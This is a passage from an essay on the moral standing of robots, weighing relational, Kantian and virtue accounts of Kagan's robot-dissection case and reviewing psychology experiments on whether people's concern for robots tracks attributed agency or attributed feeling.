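Gunkel and Coeckelbergh also say that a being's interactions with "humans and other beings" could give rise to duties, and that humans needn't be the moral reference point. If relationships between robots count, the small robot has plenty. But not every kind of relationship can be enough, since ants cooperate and the thermostats in an office block may exchange signals all day. The obvious way to distinguish the robots from thermostats is that the mother recognises her child, wants it back and plans to get it back. This makes her relationship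 with her child depend on her agency. The resulting view isn't quite Kagan's, because one robot's agency can help give standing to another, but it is much closer to his than a relational account seemed at first.

The comparison with money suggests a third possibility, that it may be a settled social fact among the robots that children count. The robots have a language and institutions, and the mother says that her child is not a mere thing. The scientist could reply that he comes from somewhere else and is not bound by the robots' customs, as a shopkeeper might refuse foreign coins. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh would surely dislike this reply, since they hope that their approach will expose how powerful groups decide who matters. But to show that the scientist must honour the robots' customs, they would need some reason why the robots count as a community whose customs bind outsiders.

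### If the mother is gone, or nobody ever finds out

These accounts have different implications when we change the story. In one variation, the mother never comes to the cage, although she is alive and wants her child back. In another, everything happens as Kagan describes, but no other human ever learns of it and the robots never find out what happened to the child.

| Account | The mother doesn't come | No one else learns what happened |
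|---|---|---|
| Kagan's view | The scientist still wrongs the child | He still wrongs the child |
| Kant-inspired argument | Weaker objection, since he has less sympathy to suppress | Weaker objection, since he sets no bad example, but his habits may still suffer |
| Sparrow's virtue account | He ignores one plea instead of two, so he seems less callous | No change |
| Relational view, ties with humans only | The child has standing only if meeting it is enough | Its standing depends on one encounter that society knows nothing about |
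| Relational view, ties between robots too | No change, since it still has a mother | No change |

The relational view gives a different result if the child never had a mother or met another robot. If ties between robots give the child standing, it now has none from that source, even though it protests and plans exactly as before. Kagan's view and the Kant-inspired argument give the same result whether the child's mother is elsewhere or it never had one, provided the scientist sees the same thing in both cases.

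Secrecy alone doesn't remove the Kantian worry, because the scientist's habits could still affect how he treats people. We can instead imagine that he is the last human alive and has an hour to live. He can't mistreat anyone afterwards, so he has no Kantian reason to spare the robot. Sparrow could still criticise his attitude, which is no better in this version. If you think the dissection is just as wrong here, his future conduct towards people isn't a good justification for your verdict. Concern about such conduct may still partly explain the verdict, because people who grow up learning that cruelty leads to more cruelty may go on condemning it even when it can't.

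Suppose there is no scientist either. Humans send an automatic drill to a planet they have good reason to think is empty, and the drill breaks open the small robot and destroys it. Nobody has been callous, nobody's habits have changed and no human has met the robot. If Kagan is right, something bad has still happened to the robot, because it had plans and can no longer carry them out. A relational view that counts only ties with humans gives us no reason to regret the accident for the robot's sake, even if its mother spends the next ten years looking for it.

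## Do experiments tie concern for robots to attributed agency or to attributed feeling?

Philosophers who disagree about the small robot mostly rely on their own reactions. Psychologists have asked many people what they think various beings can do and feel, and checked which of these beliefs go with reluctance to harm them. If readers respond to the robots' agency, as Kagan's argument requires, people should be more reluctant to harm things to which they attribute more agency, even if they think those things feel little. Most of the evidence instead links reluctance to attributed feeling, but the evidence for agency is stronger in the experiments that most resemble Kagan's story.

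### Thirteen characters and a survey

For *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Gray, Gray and Wegner ran an online survey about 13 characters, including a frog, a spaniel, a baby, an accountant, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet. Each version of the survey showed people two characters at a time and asked which had more of a particular capacity. The 18 capacities included feeling hungry and remembering things. The researchers analysed 2,399 completed surveys.

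*Taking an "Intentional Stance" on Moral Psychology* (Theriault and Young, 2014) reports that attributed experience accounted for 88% of the variation between the characters and attributed agency for another 8%. Experience included hunger, fear and pain, and agency included self-control, memory and planning.

Other versions of the survey asked people which of two characters they would find it more painful to harm, and which would deserve more punishment if both had caused someone's death. People were more reluctant to harm characters to which they attributed more experience, and more willing to punish those to which they attributed more agency. Many psychologists have since taken this to show that people protect what they think can feel and blame what they think can plan.

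The question about harm, however, is about the respondent's own feelings. You might find it more painful to hurt Charlie than Todd but still think that hurting Todd would be worse. Respondents also said which character they would save if something were about to destroy all trace of both, and their answers correlated with agency as well as experience. The scientist's dissection would destroy the small robot, so this question is arguably as relevant to Kagan's case as the one about harm.

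Theriault and Young also describe a possible explanation for why feeling matters so much. We take an "intentional stance" towards something when we predict its behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals. Robbins and Jack proposed in 2006 that we can also take a "phenomenological stance", by treating it as having feelings, and that moral concern comes from this second stance. That would explain why people can treat a chess program as trying to win and still not mind closing it.

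Psychopathy offers some indirect support for tying concern to attributed feeling. Psychopaths are good at working out what other people think, but they react less physically than others to pictures of distress. If Robbins and Jack are right, psychopaths can easily take the intentional stance but have trouble taking the phenomenal stance. In *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, McLaughlin and Rose cite later work by Robbins and Jack as evidence that people see sentience as relevant to a being's moral status.

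The pattern doesn't seem to be limited to Americans. Weisman, Legare and colleagues questioned 711 adults and 693 children in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu (*Similarities and differences in concepts of mental life among adults and children*). In all five countries, answers about cognitive abilities such as memory formed a separate group from answers about bodily sensations such as hunger. This supports part of the distinction between agency and experience, but it doesn't show which of them people care about.

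Jaeger and Bosten (2026), in *The Relation Between Attributions of Mental Capacities and Moral Standing*, tested this with 1,255 people in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines. In every country, the moral standing people gave a being depended most strongly on how much they thought it could feel pleasure and pain. This is good evidence that attributed feeling is associated with moral concern across very different cultures. It is weaker evidence against Kagan, because agency could also matter, though less strongly.

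### Planning is not quite the same as wanting

Kagan's agents have preferences and act on them. Psychologists usually measure something else when they measure agency, as the figures below from Gray and colleagues show. Each figure shows how closely a capacity is associated with a dimension, and a figure near 1 means a very close association.

| Capacity | What the survey asked about | Experience | Agency |
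|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | Feeling hungry | .97 | .15 |
| Pain | Physical or emotional pain | .89 | .41 |
| Desire | Longing or hoping for things | .76 | .64 |
| Thought | Thinking | .68 | .73 |
| Planning | Making plans and working towards a goal | .55 | .82 |
| Self-control | Restraining desires, emotions or impulses | .18 | .97 |

In the survey, desire is associated with experience slightly more than with agency, while planning is associated mainly with agency. Kagan's notion requires both desire and planning, so it draws partly on experience and partly on agency. The survey also described desire as longing or hoping, which sound like feelings. On Kagan's account, you can want tea without longing for it, but the survey had no question about wants of that kind.

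Someone who is hungry wants food, and someone who is afraid wants to get away. So when people object more to harming something they think can feel hunger and fear, they may be responding partly to its wants, which Kagan would count as agency.

Self-control is much more demanding than anything Kagan requires. A dog that steals sausages whenever it can has plenty of agency in his sense but very little self-control. So people could be indifferent to whether a being has self-control and still care whether it has goals.

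But Kagan can't simply count hunger and fear as support for his view, because most people presumably think of them as feelings, and his robots have no feelings. We can conclude only that a study of attributed agency may miss much of the agency he has in mind.

### Pushing over a robot called Drew

*Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots* (Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom, 2025) compared what children and adults think about harming a robot. In the story, a boy called Matt pushes Drew onto the ground and, in a separate episode, calls him a mean name. The story was the same for all participants, except that Drew was a boy for some, a robot for others and a toy bear for others.

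Participants said whether Matt's behaviour had hurt Drew and, if so, whether it had hurt Drew "a teeny bit", "a little bit" or "a lot". The researchers scored the answers from 0 to 3, and used the same scale for four capacities they counted as agency (self-control, memory, communication and planning) and four they counted as experience (anger, fear, hunger and happiness). The participants were 156 American adults recruited online and 116 children aged four to thirteen. Their average scores were as follows.

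| Who judged | Who Drew was | Agency | Experience | How much it hurt him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | Boy | 2.49 | 2.63 | 2.27 |
| Adults | Robot | 1.79 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Adults | Toy bear | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| Children | Boy | 2.26 | 2.50 | 2.78 |
| Children | Robot | 2.19 | 1.75 | 2.40 |
| Children | Toy bear | 0.90 | 1.25 | 2.04 |

The adults thought the robot had a good deal of agency but hardly any experience. It resembled Kagan's robots in that respect. The adults also thought the attack had hurt the robot no more than it would hurt a toy bear.

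Reinecke and colleagues then tested which ratings predicted how much the adults thought Drew was hurt. Attributed experience predicted it strongly (β = 0.77, 95% confidence interval from 0.62 to 0.91). If β is in points on the scale, as it is in the paper's comparisons between victims, an adult who rated Drew one point higher on experience typically rated him about three quarters of a point higher on hurt. Attributed agency made no clear difference (β = −0.14, interval from −0.30 to 0.03, *p* = .10). The upper end of that interval is close to zero, so if agency increased judged hurt at all, it probably did so only slightly.

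The adults were judging whether pushing Drew hurt him, not whether it was wrong, so this result counts less against agency than it seems to. People who think a robot can't feel will naturally also think that pushing it doesn't hurt. Kagan would agree with them, since he doesn't claim that the dissection hurts the small robot. The analysis was also exploratory, meaning that the researchers hadn't committed to it in advance. They don't mention adjusting it for whether Drew was a boy, a robot or a bear, so the result may largely reflect a belief that boys feel things and get hurt, while robots and bears don't.

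The adults also rated how much Matt deserved to get into trouble. Their ratings were 0.37 points lower when he attacked the robot than when he attacked a boy, and 0.93 points lower when he attacked the bear. They thought he deserved about half a point more trouble for attacking the robot than for attacking the bear, even though they thought the two were equally unhurt and almost equally lacking in feeling.

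The robot's agency could explain this, because it is the main mental difference the adults saw between the robot and the bear, but so could a robot's price. The researchers compared the attacks on the robot and the bear with the attack on the boy, but not with each other, so I wouldn't put much weight on the difference. Still, people can disapprove of harming a robot for reasons that a question about hurt won't reveal.

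### What the children thought

Someone can believe a being suffers without caring about it, so in their next experiment Reinecke and colleagues asked 148 children aged five to ten whether it was okay to push Drew or call him names, a question much closer to Kagan's. This time each child judged the boy, the robot and the bear. Attributed experience was again the better predictor of thinking it wasn't okay (β = 0.24), but attributed agency now predicted it too (β = 0.13).

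In the final experiment, 151 children each received four tokens, which they could exchange for a prize or share with a boy, a robot, a toy bear or a rock. Children gave more when they attributed more of a mind to the recipient, even after the researchers adjusted for which of the four it was. This time agency (β = 0.11) and experience (β = 0.12) predicted generosity about equally well.

Both results support Kagan less than they first seem to. In both experiments, the researchers measured agency by asking about self-control and the ability to tell right from wrong, not about wanting things. Some children also gave tokens to the rock, possibly because an experimenter was watching or because they were playing along. A child who says it isn't okay to push a robot may only mean that you shouldn't break other people's things. Reinecke and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the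 children thought the robot mattered for its own sake.

Older children attributed less of a mind to the robot than younger children did, and the decline was especially steep for experience. They also found attacking the robot more acceptable, relative to attacking the boy. Both changes could result from something else children learn between five and ten, such as that robots are machines that people buy and switch off. The decline in attributed feeling may therefore not be why older children were less concerned about the robot.

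### Experiments on monkeys and aliens

A better way to find out what people care about is to change how a being is described and see whether their judgements change. In *The Two Sources of Moral Standing*, Sytsma and Machery (2012) varied the agency and experience attributed to various creatures and asked people whether it would be acceptable for humans to carry out lethal experiments on them.

According to Theriault and Young's summary, when the creatures were monkeys, participants objected more if the monkeys could feel, but the monkeys' agency made no difference. When humans wanted to experiment on the population of a newly discovered alien race, participants objected more if the aliens had agency, and it didn't matter whether they could feel. When the victim was a single alien, agency mattered again, and the ability to feel had a small effect.

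Sytsma and Machery's study is the best experimental evidence for Kagan in this area. Its participants, like Kagan's readers, considered scientists from Earth and newly discovered aliens, and a single alien's agency affected their verdicts. Sytsma and Machery conclude that people use agency and experience as two independent cues to decide who has moral standing, which is close to Kagan's suggestion that standing has two bases.

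Sytsma and Machery define agency as "complexity of cognition and lifestyle", which makes their result hard to interpret. Complex cognition is roughly what other psychologists measure as agency, but a complex lifestyle could include art, families and politics. If so, the aliens with agency differed from the others in much the same way as Kagan's civilisation differs from the solitary robot on its moon. Participants may have objected because the aliens had a culture rather than because they had goals.

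Theriault and Young suggest that experience may matter more when people think about an individual than when they think about a group. That would fit the difference between the single alien and the population, but it explains the monkeys less well. Perhaps people still see a clever monkey as an animal but think of a clever alien race as a foreign people.

They also repeat a historical example that Sytsma and Machery use to show that agency matters. In 1550 and 1551, Sepúlveda and Las Casas debated in Valladolid whether the Spanish could rightfully enslave the indigenous people of the Americas. Sepúlveda argued that these people were uncivilised, and Las Casas replied that they had sophisticated civilisations, languages and laws. Neither argument depended on whether indigenous people could suffer.

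But this may be because nobody in Valladolid seriously doubted that the people being debated could suffer. If everyone agrees that a group can suffer but still argues about whether to enslave its members, something besides the capacity to suffer influences who people think they may enslave. This doesn't show that being civilised would have been enough to protect them if they had felt nothing.

### Who would sacrifice a robot?

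In 2019, Nijssen and colleagues asked participants to decide whether to sacrifice a robot to save a group of injured humans. According to *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019), a summary from Radboud University, participants were less willing to sacrifice the robot when they read that it had its own thoughts, experiences, pain and emotions. LMU's *Robot saved, people take the hit* adds that their willingness fell as the description gave the robot more feelings, and that many were prepared to sacrifice the injured humans instead.

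When a robot is described as having both thoughts and pain, we can't tell which of them affected people's responses. The Outline, an online magazine, reported that people spared the robot because of the feelings attributed to it, such as hunger, and that rational capacities had little to do with it. The title of Nijssen's paper also refers to robots "who feel". If these accounts are right, the experiment supports the view that feeling matters most, at least when sparing a robot means that humans die.

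That is a very demanding test, though, since people who save the humans may still think that the robot has some moral standing.

*Features of moral consideration for artificial intelligences*, a preprint of the experiment published as *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024), reports how 1,163 people judged more than 30,000 descriptions of AI systems. The researchers randomly combined 11 features, including how autonomous the system was, whether it expressed emotion and what sort of body it had. Participants said how wrong it would be to harm the system, and all 11 features affected their answers.

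Because the combinations were random, autonomous systems were no more likely than the others to be described as expressing emotion, so such descriptions can't explain the effect of autonomy. Asking people about existing robots wouldn't rule out this explanation, since people may think of the more autonomous ones as more expressive too. However, participants could still have assumed, without being told, that an autonomous system was more likely to feel something.

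### Does planning make people think a creature can feel?

Mazor, Risoli and colleagues, in *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments*, provide evidence that people do make this sort of assumption. They invented pairs of alien species that differed only in certain respects. In one pair, only one species planned ahead, keeping a tool to solve a later problem and waiting for fruit to ripen instead of eating it immediately. Participants rated how conscious each species was from 1 to 100, without being given a definition of "conscious". On average, they rated the planners about 11 points higher.

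Participants also imagined a fire that would kill one of two groups of aliens, and chose which group to save. The first participant in a sequence chose between ten planners and ten non-planners. Each time a participant saved the planners, the group of non-planners grew by one for the next participant. Each time a participant saved the non-planners, it shrank by one. By the end of five sequences of ten people each, the non-planner group had grown to an average of 13.6, so participants tended to save the planners even when the non-planners outnumbered them.

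Mazor and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of people who usually saved the larger group and otherwise chose at random, and the average never exceeded 12. So the preference for planners was real, but 50 people are too few to show exactly how many non-planners they thought one planner was worth.

People preferred to save creatures that planned ahead, which is a form of agency. But they also thought those creatures were more conscious, so we can't tell whether they cared about the planning itself or about the experience they inferred from it. The same problem may affect intuitions about Kagan's robots, which make far more elaborate plans than keeping a tool for tomorrow.

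Aliens that seemed more conscious didn't always receive more concern. In another pair, only one species recognised itself in a mirror and tried to hide when caught stealing food. Participants rated it about 17 points more conscious than the other, the largest difference in the experiment, but the rival group in the fire grew only to 11.6 members. Later experiments confirmed that signs of self-awareness affected people's moral choices less than signs of visual awareness did, although both made the aliens seem more conscious.

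Even trying to predict what a machine will do may lead people to attribute feelings to it. Theriault and Young describe an experiment by Waytz and colleagues in which people watched videos of robots doing tasks such as clearing dishes from a table. Some participants earned money for correctly predicting what the robot would do next, and they rated the robots higher than other viewers did on a set of qualities that included intentions, consciousness and emotions. A reader who wonders what the robot mother will do next may well attribute feelings to it for the same reason.

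### Does harm make a victim seem to have more of a mind?

So far I have assumed that people first decide what a being can feel and then decide how much harming it matters, but the influence could also run the other way. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012), in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, argue that people understand wrongdoing through a mental template with two roles, an agent who intends harm and a victim who suffers it. If only one is obvious, people may infer the other. Theriault and Young call this "dyadic completion" and mention that people report more pain from a harm when they think it was intentional.

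If the same thing happens with robots, people who read about a scientist deliberately cutting open a robot may attribute suffering to it because the scene looks like a crime. Attributed experience and moral concern would then correlate partly because concern leads people to attribute experience. This could have affected the ratings in Reinecke's study, where participants rated Drew's mind after or alongside a story in which somebody attacked him.

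Kagan's choice of victim may make this more likely. Gray and Wegner (2009) note in *Moral typecasting* that people often see a child as more vulnerable and sensitive to harm than an adult, but less responsible for its actions. The small robot fits the role of suffering victim much better than a robot politician would.

The evidence for dyadic completion is somewhat indirect. Gray and Wegner found that American states with worse health had more religious belief, and they suggested that people who see suffering look for someone responsible. But this is a correlation between states, and it doesn't test whether people who see a crime infer that someone suffered. Theriault and Young support the claim that people do this mainly with everyday examples, such as people who disapprove of drug use and insist that it must harm somebody.

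### Is perceived mind the right place to look?

People may also decide whether a being matters morally without thinking much about its mind. In his doctoral dissertation, *Murdering and Murderable Minds*, LaTourelle (2022) challenges the assumption that a being's perceived mind explains the moral standing people give it. (He calls this moral status, a term he also uses for being responsible for one's actions.) He compared ratings of the minds of men, androids, bears and trees with judgements about killing, murdering and wronging, and repeated the work with new measures of perceived mind. He concludes that perceived mind can't explain some important intuitions, especially about unjustified killing.

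LaTourelle suggests that people may have an innate template for moral status and, as they grow up, learn which beings fit it. This could be another explanation for how the children in Reinecke's study responded. They might start by granting moral status to almost anything, even a rock, and then learn to exclude robots. Their beliefs about what robots feel could result from that decision instead of causing it.

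Many people apply the word "murder" only to human victims, so someone who says that you can't murder a bear may still think that you wrong the bear by shooting it for fun. But LaTourelle's general point matters for Kagan. Readers who hear that the robots have nations, music and mothers may classify them as people. They would then object to the dissection as they would to killing any other person, without first considering the robots' plans or feelings.

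In four studies of how people judge animals, *Cruel nature* found that a harmful disposition also affected the animals' perceived moral standing, independently of intelligence and the capacity to feel. This may hide some of agency's influence. A robot that makes clever plans might seem both more worthy of respect and more dangerous, and if these reactions cancel out, researchers will find no overall effect of agency. Kagan's robots threaten nobody in the story, so readers may have no such reason to hold their agency against them.

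### From Kismet to Kagan's robots

Feeling can matter to people's judgments even if they think agency is enough for moral standing. Suppose everyone agrees with Kagan that agency and sentience are each enough, and we ask whether it is wrong to harm each of four beings, scoring 1 for wrong and 0 for not wrong.

| Being | Has agency? | Feels? | Wrong to harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult human | Yes | Yes | 1 |
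| Newborn baby | No | Yes | 1 |
| Toy bear | No | No | 0 |
| Kagan's robot | Yes | No | 1 |

If we leave out the robot, feeling explains every answer, because the human and the baby feel and the bear doesn't. Agency adds nothing to the explanation. When we include the robot, the average is 1 for beings with agency and 0.5 for those without. The averages for beings with and without feeling are also 1 and 0.5, so agency and feeling now make the same difference. A survey without a convincing example of an unfeeling agent can therefore make agency look irrelevant even when its respondents agree entirely with Kagan.

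The robots in most of these studies aren't convincing examples of agents. Gray and colleagues introduced Kismet as a "sociable" robot that communicates by gaze, facial expression, posture and babbling, but didn't tell participants that it had ambitions. Drew scored fairly well for memory, communication, planning and self-control, but people may have been thinking of stored data and a programmed routine. Someone could consistently accept unplugging a machine like that and still object to dissecting a robot that had spent years deciding how to live.

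A company may be a better everyday example of something people treat as an agent without feelings. Theriault and Young report a study by Knobe and Prinz in which people found it natural to say that a corporation believes new stores will increase its revenue, but not that it feels depressed when they fail. Most of us don't think a court wrongs a bankrupt company itself by winding it up, even if the company had plans. This is slight evidence that agency alone isn't enough for moral concern.

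But companies also lack much of what Kagan's robots have. Sytsma and Machery point out that a company can't cry or lose sleep, which may be why people are reluctant to call it depressed. A company also has no body, and its plans are hard to separate from its directors' plans. Students in Hong Kong were more willing than American students to attribute feelings to groups.

The alien experiments come closer to Kagan's case because they provide some evidence that concern depends on attributed agency, while experiments with familiar robots provide little. But participants may have assumed that the aliens felt something regardless of the description, and Kagan's readers may assume the same about his robots.

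## Do stories, pleading, art and social ties change how people treat robots?

The experiments on Drew and the aliens mostly linked people's moral judgements to what they believed about a being's mind. Other researchers have varied other parts of the situation, such as the story people hear about a robot or whether it objects to what they are about to do. Their results show whether the features of Kagan's story that might explain our intuitions instead of agency can affect how people respond at all.

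These researchers didn't all measure the same thing. You might hesitate before harming a robot, feel sorry for it, or judge that you would be wronging it. Kagan's argument depends on the judgement. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier experiment in which people's behaviour didn't match their feelings. Christoph Bartneck and other researchers repeated one of Stanley Milgram's obedience studies with a robot as the victim. Milgram had told people to punish a student's mistakes with increasingly strong electric shocks. The student was only pretending to receive them, but eventually begged the participant to stop. In the comparable version of Milgram's study, 40% of participants went all the way to 450 volts. With the robot, everybody did, although they were uncomfortable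 and showed compassion for it.

In another experiment, every participant obeyed an instruction to destroy a small robot with a hammer, and most giggled or laughed as they hit it. They may have laughed to release tension.

Feeling sorry for a robot evidently doesn't stop people from hurting it when told to. They may still think the robot matters morally, since many of Milgram's participants also obeyed orders to hurt someone they believed was a person in pain.

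### A past and a future

Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) asked people to strike a small robot after giving some of them a backstory about it. Banks reports in *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy* (2021) that people may hesitate more to torture or kill a robot with a personal history, though perhaps only if they are already very empathetic.

A backstory doesn't make a robot any better at planning, so this extra hesitation isn't a response to what the robot can do, though it could be a response to agency that people imagine. A story that says a robot likes exploring gives people a preference to attribute to it and a reason to find it charming. Kagan's readers know the robots only through a story that does both.

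Kagan sets the story in the distant future, which may also affect how people respond. Pauketat and Anthis (2022), in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, found that Americans credited future AIs with more mental ability than current ones and gave their feelings more weight. Their 283 participants rated how far AIs could think, feel and control themselves on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average was 36 for AIs that existed at the time and 55 for future ones. Participants also rated whether an AI's feelings were worth as much as a human's on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 1.9 for current AIs and 3.2 for future ones.

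These participants reasonably expected future machines to be more advanced. Kagan's readers may bring the same expectation to his story, but there it is false, because his robots feel nothing no matter how far in the future the story is set.

### Robots that object

Horstmann and colleagues tested pleading in an experiment with 85 participants, nearly all of them students. Each participant spent about ten minutes planning a weekly schedule and playing a question-and-answer game with a robot, which an experimenter secretly controlled from another room. The robot either was sociable and talked about its experiences and preferences, or stuck to the task. Afterwards, participants could choose whether to switch it off, and the robot either objected or said nothing. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the four combinations.

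People were more likely to leave the robot on when it objected. This is good evidence that pleading affects what people do, because participants were assigned at random, so kinder people were no more likely to meet the objecting robot.

Which part of the objection moved them is less clear. The robot protested and expressed fear, so anyone who took this at face value learned both that it wanted to stay on and that it was afraid. Horstmann and colleagues had predicted the result because they expected people to see an objection as a sign of the robot's own will and to think it wrong to override someone's will. That explanation fits Kagan's view very well. But people could equally have been responding to the fear, and the experiment didn't include a robot that calmly stated a preference.

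Both explanations may assume more thought than the participants gave. Horstmann and colleagues base their work on media equation theory, according to which people apply social rules to machines without thinking. In a passage that ZME Science quotes, they conclude that a robot's objection leads people to treat it "rather as a real person than just a machine". People can do this from habit, just as they might lower their voices in an empty church without believing anyone will hear. So a participant who left the robot on may simply have been polite.

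The time people took to decide is even more ambiguous. Participants took longest when the robot had focused only on its task and then objected. Horstmann and colleagues hadn't expected this, and suggest that the emotional objection clashed with the impression people had already formed. If so, hesitation partly reflects surprise, which makes it a poor measure of moral concern in experiments on backstories too. Participants also liked the sociable robot more, and those who liked the robot more found the situation more stressful, but feeling stressed doesn't necessarily mean they were morally concerned about the robot.

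In Kagan's story, the victim protests but its mother does most of the pleading. Two studies involve similar situations. According to Banks, Connolly and colleagues (2020) found that people were more likely to intervene when a robot was being abused if other robots standing by expressed sadness. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* mentions a study by Tanibe and colleagues (2017) in which people who saw a damaged robot receive help attributed more feeling to it and showed it more moral consideration.

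Kagan's robot mother is distressed and comes to help. If readers respond to her as people did in these studies, her arrival makes them care more about her child and more likely to think that it feels something, even though the child has no more plans than it had before.

### Getting to know a robot

In 2012, Kahn and colleagues studied how children and teenagers viewed a robot they had met. According to Banks's summary, the children said robots deserve fair treatment, though not necessarily liberty or rights. The 15-year-olds were less likely than the younger children to see the robot as a being with a mind and a moral claim on them.

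Fairness without liberty is an odd combination by human standards, since we don't usually think a person kept in a cupboard is being treated fairly. The children may have been thinking of fairness in games and turn-taking. If so, we can't tell from their answers whether they would have agreed with the robot mother, who claims a right for her child against a scientist who has locked it up.

Teenagers responded less strongly than younger children to the same kind of encounter, so the response depends partly on the person. A defender of the relational view could answer that teenagers have merely had longer to learn their society's idea of what a robot is.

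Adults treat robots better when they have some tie to them. Banks mentions a later experiment by Kahn and colleagues in which people were more likely to reveal a robot's secret if the robot had shown only rudimentary social behaviour. In a study by Fraune and colleagues, people were less willing to inflict discomfort on robots from their own group than on humans from a different one, so group membership apparently mattered more than being human, at least when the only harm was discomfort.

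This kind of loyalty can't explain why readers object to dissecting Kagan's robot. They have never played a game with it, and it belongs to a foreign civilisation that their own side has just invaded. If anything, team loyalty should make them favour the scientist.

### Pictures by a machine

Readers might also respect Kagan's robots because they make art. Lima, Zhunis and colleagues (2021), in *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI*, tested whether seeing pictures made by an AI changes what people think of the AI.

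The researchers generated images with a program trained on more than 81,000 paintings and chose the ten whose origin people found hardest to guess. In the first experiment, 140 people put a price on each picture and answered questions about the program's mind on a scale from 0 to 4. Some saw the pictures first and others answered the questions first. Seeing the pictures first made no clear difference to how much agency people attributed to the program (1.85 on average) or how much experience (0.34 on average).

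In the second experiment, 263 participants answered more direct questions about the program's moral standing, such as whether it had legitimate interests, could have rights or deserved protection. Some rated it before seeing any pictures. The others first priced the pictures and then saw what other people had supposedly offered, which for some groups was three times too high or three times too low. The average rating of moral standing was only 1.17 out of 4 and didn't differ clearly between the groups. People who saw the inflated prices even attributed less agency to the program than those who rated it before seeing the pictures (1.31 against 1.86).

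Thinking about the mental abilities the program lacked seems to have made people value its art less. In the first experiment, participants who began with the questions about its mind valued the pictures at about $2,150 each on average, compared with about $3,240 for those who began with the pictures.

These results count against the idea that people raise a machine's standing whenever they see that it can make attractive pictures. They are weaker evidence about small effects, because Lima and colleagues planned the first experiment to detect medium-sized ones. The deflated prices also failed as a test, since participants who saw them didn't lower their own offers any more than participants who saw the true median. Most studies have examined the reverse, how attitudes to AI affect the enjoyment of its art, as Malecki et al. (2025) point out in *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on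 aesthetic appreciation*.

The experiments also leave out most of what makes art impressive in Kagan's story. The program made pictures because somebody ran it, and it had no audience of its own kind. Kagan's robots have a literature, which suggests that they have something to tell one another. A reader could be unmoved by ten pictures from a program and still think it terrible to harm a robot from a society with poets.

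### Hitting a robot with a hockey stick

The kicking of Spot, the Boston Dynamics robot dog, caused enough outcry that the animal-rights organisation PETA commented, saying it wouldn't lose sleep over the incident. But people who complain online are a biased sample. Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel (2020), in *I saw it on YouTube!*, showed videos of this kind to 160 people who had signed up for a paid survey.

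Each participant watched one of five videos, chosen at random. In four of them, Spot or a humanlike robot called Atlas either demonstrated its abilities or tried to do something while a human struck it or otherwise got in its way. The fifth showed a Roomba vacuum cleaner, which nobody attacked.

Küster and colleagues found that viewers thought Spot, a dog-shaped robot, was less conscious when they saw it being abused than when they saw it opening a door. They had expected the opposite, in line with earlier studies which found that people attribute more of a mind to a robot when someone harms it on purpose. Opening a door probably made Spot seem more conscious because people don't expect that of anything shaped like a dog. Since the two videos differed in more than the abuse, comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of abuse.

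Viewers thought the two abused robots, Atlas and Spot, were about equally conscious, but that Atlas deserved more compassion and protection. On a scale from 1 (definitely wrong) to 7 (definitely right), they rated the human's behaviour 3.1 on average for harming Atlas and 3.9 for harming Spot, which is almost neutral. The difference between these ratings only just reached statistical significance, and was no longer significant after adjusting for participants' gender.

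Küster and colleagues, who include Gunkel, conclude that people may grant a robot moral standing without first deciding that it is conscious, which they take to support the relational view. Kagan could accept the point about consciousness, since he also thinks that standing doesn't depend on it. But the result doesn't support the idea that concern tracks agency, because across the videos, viewers attributed more agency to Spot than to Atlas and still showed more concern for Atlas.

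Atlas has a head, two arms and two legs, and this humanlike shape is the obvious explanation for the extra concern. It is a bad reason to think that a robot matters more morally. The question of whether the robot deserved compassion and protection also combines sympathy with moral judgement, so a viewer who felt sympathy but made no moral judgement might still have given Atlas a high score.

### Eleven features at once

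Each of these experiments changed only one or two features, but Kagan's robots have a dozen interesting ones. Ladak, Harris and Anthis compared eleven features in descriptions of AI systems in a single study, using a conjoint design, a method common in market research.

A car manufacturer might use a conjoint experiment to find out whether buyers like red. A computer randomly assigns colours, prices and engines to thousands of pairs of cars, and people choose one car from each pair. If they choose red cars more often, lower prices can't be the reason, because price was assigned independently of colour.

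Ladak and his co-authors did the same with "artificial beings". Each of their American participants saw 13 pairs of descriptions and chose which being it would be more wrong to harm. The descriptions covered seven of the eleven features, usually by saying whether the being had the feature "not at all", "somewhat" or "to a great extent". The effect of autonomy, for example, is

P(chosen | highly autonomous) − P(chosen | not at all autonomous),

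averaged over all the combinations of other features. The estimate was 10.6 percentage points. So if people chose beings without autonomy 45% of the time, they would choose highly autonomous ones about 56% of the time.

The table compares the largest amount of each feature with none of it, except where it gives another comparison.

| Feature | Effect in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
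|---|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgements | 23.7 | 21.3 to 26.1 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 | 19.8 to 24.4 |
| Recognises emotions | 18.4 | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 | 15.3 to 19.8 |
| Humanlike body, compared with no body | 15.9 | 13.5 to 18.4 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 | 9.9 to 14.5 |
| Uses human language | 11.3 | 9.3 to 13.3 |
| Autonomy | 10.6 | 8.4 to 12.8 |
| Complex program | 9.1 | 7.1 to 11.2 |
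| Great intelligence, compared with some | 8.4 | 6.5 to 10.2 |
| Robot-like body, compared with no body | 6.6 | 4.6 to 8.6 |

Expressing emotions had about twice the effect of autonomy. Cooperation and a humanlike body also had clearly larger effects than autonomy. At first sight, these results count against the idea that people respond mainly to agency.

But autonomy meant only that the being behaves "without the need for human control". A street lamp that comes on at dusk meets that description, though it doesn't want anything. The researchers considered including "having goals" but left it out because people often regard goals as part of intelligence. They defined intelligence as using abilities such as memory, learning and planning to achieve goals. That definition is much closer to Kagan's notion of agency.

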